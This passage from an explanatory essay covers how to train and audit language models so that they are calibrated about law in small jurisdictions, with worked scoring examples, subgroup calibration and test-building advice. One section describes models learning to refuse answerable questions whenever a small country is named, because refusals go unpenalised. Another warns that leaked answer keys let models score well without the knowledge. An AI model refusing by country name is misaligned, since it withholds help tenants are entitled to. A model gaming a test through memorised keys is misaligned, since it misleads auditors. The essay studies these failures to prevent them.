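A training set that covers many jurisdictions could teach a model to expect such differences. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions from each of 60 jurisdictions, at least half of which are poorly documented. Lawyers or law librarians would verify each answer against a primary source and record the date. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that similar expert work takes half an hour to an hour per question, so the 6,000 questions would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

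The developer would split each question into the general principle, the exact rule and the authority for that rule. The model would answer each part many times so that the developer could see which parts it had learned. The developer would then reward each part separately, penalizing false deadlines and section numbers more than a misstated principle.

| Training question | Response that should earn the most |
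|---|---|
| How long does a Californian landlord have to return a deposit? | The number of days |
| Must a landlord on a small island return a deposit? | The general principle, with the reason for believing it |
| Which section of that island's act says so? | The number if the model has learned it, and otherwise a statement that it doesn't know |
| What does section 9 of the island's Fair Rents Act 2016, an invented statute, require? | A statement that it can't confirm that the act exists |
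| What does section 9 of a real but obscure island act require? | The rule if the model has learned it, and otherwise the same statement |
| How long is a time limit that parliament changed in 2022? | The current limit, or a warning that the limit may have changed |

Training should mix the invented statutes with real but obscure ones. If every unfamiliar title in training were fake, the model would learn to deny that obscure acts exist. It usually can't tell the two apart from memory, so in both cases it should say what it can't confirm. For a well-documented country, it may know enough to say that an invented act doesn't exist.

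The developer should exclude some whole jurisdictions from training and use them only for testing. Otherwise, the model could learn how reliable it is on a particular island's act from other questions about that act. Former colonies sometimes have nearly identical statutes, so jurisdictions that copied from one another should go in the same group. For example, if Saint Alder is in the test group, any neighbour with the same tenancy act should be too.

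### Hedging by country name

Training that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals can teach a model to refuse questions about small countries that it could answer. Suppose the training set includes 100 section-number questions about small jurisdictions, and the model knows 20 of the answers and would guess the other 80 wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4, and a refusal scores 0, then answering everything scores −300, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the 20 it knows scores 20.

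Refusing whenever a small country appears therefore brings 300 of the 320 points available from training. A model that also learns which section numbers it can recall correctly gains only 20 more, so training encourages this much less. Refusal can spread far, as it did when the R-Tuning model declined the mathematics questions.

The developer could balance the set by including as many questions about small countries that the model can answer as ones it can't. If the model knew 50 of the 100 answers, the crude rule would earn 150 of the 200 available points. The developer should also include obscure Californian provisions that the model doesn't know, so that a familiar jurisdiction doesn't guarantee a right answer. Balancing the set changes how often the model is right, so the developer would then have to recalibrate the model's probabilities on a set that mixes these questions in realistic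 proportions.

A model that hedges based only on the jurisdiction's name can still appear calibrated, but a tenant asking for help would see the same level of doubt attached to a near-certain legal principle and a guessed section number.

The country's name is still useful evidence, since a section number from Saint Alder deserves more doubt than one from California. The model should also consider what kind of fact is involved and whether there are signs that it has learned that fact. If it relied on the country's name alone, it could decline to tell the tenant that landlords have to return deposits.

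### Adding the missing law

A developer could instead add Saint Alder's statutes to the training data. A model that had learned the rule in section 34(2) would be more useful to the tenant than one that clearly admitted it didn't know the rule.

But a single copy of the act may not be enough, because recall depends heavily on how many documents repeat a fact. Training on new facts can also increase guessing. In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, such training at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. When Wei and colleagues simply trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the correct answers, its share of wrong answers without retrieval rose from 53.1% to 75.2% on average. They suggest that the model had learned to answer questions beyond its knowledge. In the Korean fire-safety test, training on legal texts likewise made models less likely to report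 that a needed provision was missing.

The added text also goes out of date with the next amendment. A developer who obtains the island's statutes should therefore make them searchable first, because replacing one file is easier than retraining a model. Adding them to the training data as well could help the model recognise the right act and read it correctly.

The developer would then need to repeat the calibration work. The model may have learned section numbers it didn't know before, so old "I don't know" labels could teach it to withhold correct answers. Its confidence signals may also change. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened these signals, and that a probe worked well afterwards because they had refitted it to the newly trained model.

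## How could a model's calibration about unfamiliar law be audited?

A developer who has trained a model to admit gaps in its knowledge still has to check that it does so when asked about Saint Alder's law. A single calibration score for a whole test can't show this, because a small jurisdiction supplies too few of the questions to change the score much.

### How an overall score hides a small jurisdiction

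Suppose 95% of a test's questions are about well-known law and 5% are about little-known law.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known law (95%) | 90% | 92% | 2 points underconfident |
| Little-known law (5%) | 85% | 45% | 40 points overconfident |
| Whole test | 89.75% | 89.65% | 0.1 points overconfident |

If a model is underconfident by 2 points on the 95% of its answers that concern well-known law, and overconfident by 40 points on the 5% that concern little-known law, the two errors nearly cancel when averaged over all answers. Expected calibration error avoids this cancellation if the two sets of answers fall into different confidence bins, but it is still only 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 points, and most people would call that model well calibrated.

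Accuracy figures have the same weakness. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, the three models got 60–71% of all the questions right. They got 89–93% right on the European regulation and 29–46% on the Saudi one.

*Calibration by group* requires confidence to match accuracy within each group of questions, at every level of confidence:

P(right | confidence = p, group = g) = p

A model must therefore be calibrated on its answers about Saint Alder, however well it does on California. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that can overlap. The tenant's question could belong to the groups "Saint Alder", "housing" and "section numbers". The overlap is useful because a model could be calibrated for Saint Alder on average while being underconfident about general principles and overconfident about section numbers.

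As defined in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), the guarantee covers only the listed groups, so an auditor has to list the small jurisdictions. Grouping questions by how well known their subject is can also help. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that calibrating subgroups separately matched confidence to accuracy better than applying one correction to all questions.

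The tolerance that Detommaso and colleagues use is too lenient for little-known law. A group passes if its average squared calibration error is below α / P(g), where α is a tolerance that the auditor chooses and P(g) is the group's share of the questions. If α is 0.01 and the little-known law makes up 5% of the questions, its limit is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20. A model that is off by 40 points has a squared error of 0.40² = 0.16, so it passes. On the well-known law, it would fail with an error of about 10 points. An auditor should apply the same limit to every jurisdiction.

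### Building the test

An auditor could start by counting the web pages that mention each jurisdiction's main statutes, then choose four jurisdictions with many pages, four with some and four with very few. Population would be a poor substitute for these counts. The auditor should treat states and provinces as separate jurisdictions from their countries, since a model can be much more accurate about a federal employment act than about a state tenancy act.

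The auditor then poses the same practical problems for every jurisdiction, as in the three-city comparison. For each place in their test, Yang and colleagues recorded a summary of the rule, the expected conclusion and the supporting authorities. They also prepared at least three jurisdiction-specific errors for each issue, which would help an auditor recognise a rule from the wrong country.

Local lawyers write the answer key. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend recording the date, the jurisdiction, the type of user, the acceptable authorities and the version of each source. The entry for the tenant's question might be "21 days, section 34(2) of the Residential Tenancies Act 2011 as amended in 2022, checked on 1 December 2026". Liao was able to take answers from two commercial guides to Taiwan's bar exam and check them against an official database. Saint Alder is unlikely to have such guides,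 so its lawyers would have to write the answers from the act itself.

The test also needs questions with no valid answer, such as questions about invented statutes and repealed provisions. These made up 18 of the 60 questions on each law in the Saudi test. Two of four replies about an article that Saudi Arabia had repealed described it as still in force. When a deadline appeared only in the implementing regulations, six of nine replies cited an article of the statute for it. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they show two errors that an ordinary test would miss.

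Another kind of question pairs a real article with the wrong subject and asks whether the pairing is right. The models accepted 19% of the false pairings but confirmed only 58% of the true ones. An audit needs both true and false pairings, because a model that always said "no" would pass a test with only false ones.

The auditor should ask each question in English and the local language, after a person has checked that the legal terms match. Each version should be asked with and without web search, both in the consumer chatbot and through the developer interface, which gives software direct access to the model. The three-city, Colombian and Saudi tests all used developer interfaces with the randomness setting at zero. A consumer chatbot may have different settings, hidden instructions and search, so a tenant could get a different answer. The auditor should also record the product version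 and the date, because companies update these products.

The auditor records whether each part of a reply is right, wrong, hedged or a refusal, and also marks whether each hedged statement is right. Taranukhin and Shwartz would give a reply no credit for handling uncertainty if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled law. A reply that refuses everything when it could have answered in part would receive limited credit.

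An audit should also examine wrong section numbers. On answerable Saudi questions, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. In 15 replies to trap questions, a well-known European article covered the same subject, but none of the replies used its number. The wrong numbers seem to be guesses within the Saudi law's numbering, which makes them harder for a lay reader to notice.

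### What to measure

Suppose the test has 100 answerable questions about Saint Alder. A model answers 60 of them, with an average confidence of 85%, and gets 36 right. It declines the other 40. The auditor then makes it answer those 40, and it gets 10 right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error among answered questions | 24 / 60 | 40% |
| Coverage | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Difference between confidence and accuracy | 85% − 60% | 25 points overconfident |
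| False refusals | 10 / 40 | 25% of refusals |

The auditor has to report the error rate together with coverage, the share of questions the model answered, since a model that declined every question would make no errors. Hedged answers count as answered, at the confidence their wording conveys. With enough answers, the auditor should also compare confidence and accuracy within each confidence bin, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel out underconfidence in another in the overall average.

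The Saudi test instead counted every "unsure" reply to an answerable question as incorrect, though it reported these separately as the safer kind of failure. By that measure, all 40 refusals in the example would be failures, even though the model would have got 30 of the questions wrong if it had answered. Making the model answer distinguishes refusals that prevented errors from those that withheld correct answers, although a few of the ten right answers may be lucky guesses.

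### Scoring the answer and the authority together

The tenant needs both the right number of days and the section that contains the rule. Liao's study of Taiwanese bar exam questions shows how often models get one right without the other. The four models added citations without being asked, and a program checked whether these included the article that governed each question. The table shows the share of replies in each of the four possible categories.

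| Model and subject | Answer and article right | Only the answer right | Only the article right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, civil | 8.2% | 63.1% | 2.7% | 26.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, civil | 2.0% | 40.5% | 5.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, civil | 4.4% | 32.7% | 3.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash, civil | 41.1% | 33.6% | 12.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, criminal | 21.6% | 42.4% | 15.2% | 20.8% |
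| LLaMA-3.3-70B, criminal | 18.5% | 27.5% | 21.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, criminal | 17.5% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash, criminal | 44.8% | 24.0% | 21.0% | 10.2% |

Scoring only the answers would give Gemma 71.3% on civil law, but just 8.2% of its replies also cited the governing article. A correct citation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since 15–22% of replies in criminal law cited the right article but chose the wrong option.

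An audit of calibration needs to split the "only the answer right" column, because it combines replies that cite the wrong article with replies that cite none. Of Gemma's 63.1% in civil law, 41.0 points come from wrong citations and 22.1 from replies without a citation. When the model answers the tenant, it should leave out an article number it doesn't know. On one question governed by article 1146 of the Civil Code, Gemma chose the right option in all five attempts but cited other articles 15 times and never cited article 1146.

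The program was also lenient, counting a reply as right if it cited the governing article anywhere, even alongside irrelevant ones. Such mixed replies outnumbered those citing the governing article alone. A tenant who received three section numbers wouldn't know which to use, so an audit should also report the share of citations that are correct. The program may have been too strict in other cases, because a second provision can sometimes support the same answer. The lawyers writing the key should therefore list every acceptable provision.

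### How many questions, and at what cost?

For a rate such as accuracy, the number of questions needed for a margin of error m, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Auditors don't know the true rate p in advance, so they assume 0.5, which requires the most questions. A margin of 5 points then needs 385 questions, and a margin of 10 points needs 97. Each jurisdiction needs its own sample of that size, counting only the questions the model answers. If the model answers 60% of questions, the auditor needs to ask 162 to get 97 answers.

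An audit needs fewer questions to detect a large failure. With 25 answers, the margin of error is about 20 points, which is enough to detect overconfidence of 40 points. Ranking similar models takes far more questions. On the 305 multiple-choice questions in the Colombian test, Manrique and colleagues could not statistically distinguish Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, which scored between 85.6% and 86.9%.

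If an auditor asks 97 questions in two languages, with and without search, and through two interfaces, the model gives 776 replies. These aren't 776 independent results, because a model that has learned the wrong section number will probably repeat it in most of its eight replies to that question. The margin of error therefore depends mainly on the number of questions.

Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate of half an hour to an hour of expert work per question gives the following costs for the answer key.

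| Margin of error | Questions per jurisdiction | Hours per jurisdiction | Hours for 12 jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 49–97 | 582–1,164 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 193–385 | 2,310–4,620 |

Finding people to do the work may be harder. According to Aftahee and colleagues, Bangladesh has about 40,000 registered lawyers for more than 165 million people. At that ratio, Saint Alder would have about 22 lawyers. If three of them shared the work, the smaller test could take each 32 hours and the larger one 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. For most small jurisdictions, a margin of 10 points is a more realistic aim. A law librarian could also draft the entries for the lawyers to check.

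### Automatic judges may not know the law either

A lawyer would need about 39 hours to mark one model's 776 replies at three minutes each. Researchers often save this time by using an *automatic judge*, a language model that marks other models' answers. If the judge has not learned Saint Alder's act, it may accept a false section number because it looks plausible, so the auditor has to give the judge the lawyers' answer key.

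An automated judge can grade answers well when it has an answer key. In the Korean fire-safety test, Chae and colleagues compared a judge's marks for GPT-4o's answers with human marks, using the fire agency's official answers as the key, and the two matched in 88.3% of cases. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Its marks therefore gave an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human marks, a gap that would make a perfectly calibrated model look about 10 points overconfident.

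The Colombian judge was also too strict, but it ranked the models almost as the human experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Such a judge can help someone choose between models, but a calibration audit depends on the actual error rate.

Model graders and lawyers can also differ on which model is best. In Bangladesh, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its highest average mark to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 Mini. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the official exam for a Polish tribunal that decides public procurement disputes. The real examining committee failed every model on the written part, and the model graders' marks often differed from the committee's.

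Using several judges helps somewhat. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, cites research in which combining three judges with the full grading context improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But agreement between judges doesn't prove accuracy. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, three judges agreed with one another fairly often, but their marks correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16–0.33. The human marks may have varied too little for a strong correlation, since the annotators almost always agreed.

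There is little evidence on how well automatic judges work in smaller languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight did not report checking the judge, and none of the 33 covered a Pacific Island language. A judge that works in English may therefore misread replies in Saint Alder's creole.

A simple program can check section numbers against the answer key. For the rest, an automatic judge with the key can mark most replies, while local lawyers mark a random sample from every jurisdiction and language. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of answers about Saint Alder but only 2% of those about California, part of the measured difference between the two jurisdictions will come from the judge.

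### Leaked questions, new law and disagreement

If an auditor publishes the test, its questions and answers may enter the training data of later models. For a small jurisdiction, the answer key could become one of the few web pages that state the jurisdiction's section numbers. A model might then learn those 97 provisions and score well while knowing little of the remaining law. The auditor can reduce this risk by publishing only a few examples. The auditor has to send the questions to the company that runs the model, but can keep the answers offline and write some new questions for each round.

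Amendments can make the answer key wrong. If the legislature changes 5% of the tested provisions in a year, about five of the 97 answers will be out of date by the next audit, so someone should recheck the key just before each round. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest adding a new question for the current rule and keeping the old one with its original date, to test whether models can tell past law from present law. Results for law that changed after a model's training should appear separately, because a model without search has no access to the new rule, though it can still include a warning that the rule may have changed.

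Lawyers may also disagree about the answer, as the two who marked replies for Curran and colleagues sometimes did. The Colombian project had specialists review its questions but did not measure whether two experts would independently reach the same answer. One question that all 15 models got wrong concerned a contested doctrine, so the answer key may have listed only one of several defensible answers.

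Two lawyers should therefore write each answer independently, with a third helping to resolve differences. If they still disagree, they should record in the answer key that the law is unsettled, and a model should get credit for giving that answer. On an island with 22 lawyers, the third could be a retired judge or an academic abroad. Marking could follow the Bangladeshi project, in which three lawyers first marked 20 sample replies together to agree on standards, then marked the others in random order without knowing which model had written them.

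### Who could run the audit?

Universities have done much of this work. Researchers at Universidad de los Andes built the Colombian test, and a researcher at King Abdulaziz University built the Saudi one. Public bodies can do it too. Poland's Public Procurement Office initiated the exam study to help decide how far the tribunal it supports should use language models. Liao works at Taiwan's Ministry of Justice but does not present the study as an official audit.

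Legal aid organisations know which questions people ask and where a wrong answer does the most harm, but they have little staff time. Bar associations can recruit qualified lawyers more easily. Because their members compete with chatbots for some work, the associations should publish their methods and let others check the marking. Government AI safety institutes have experience testing models, and some have access before release, but they would need local lawyers to write the answer key.

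These organisations could divide the work. For a group of Pacific states, an institute could run the tests and pay the lawyers, and the University of the South Pacific, which already hosts the region's free law database, could coordinate the answer keys. Neighbouring states that copied the same act could share questions, as long as a local lawyer checked each state's amendments.

Developers are in the best position to repeat the audit for every new version. The companies that make the leading models did not produce the national tests from Colombia, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. Developers have published general-knowledge scores by language, but these can't replace results by jurisdiction, because a score for English combines Los Angeles with Saint Alder. A useful report would list error, coverage, calibration and false refusals for each jurisdiction, with the number of questions beside every figure.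 An outside body should hold the private questions so the developer can't train on them.
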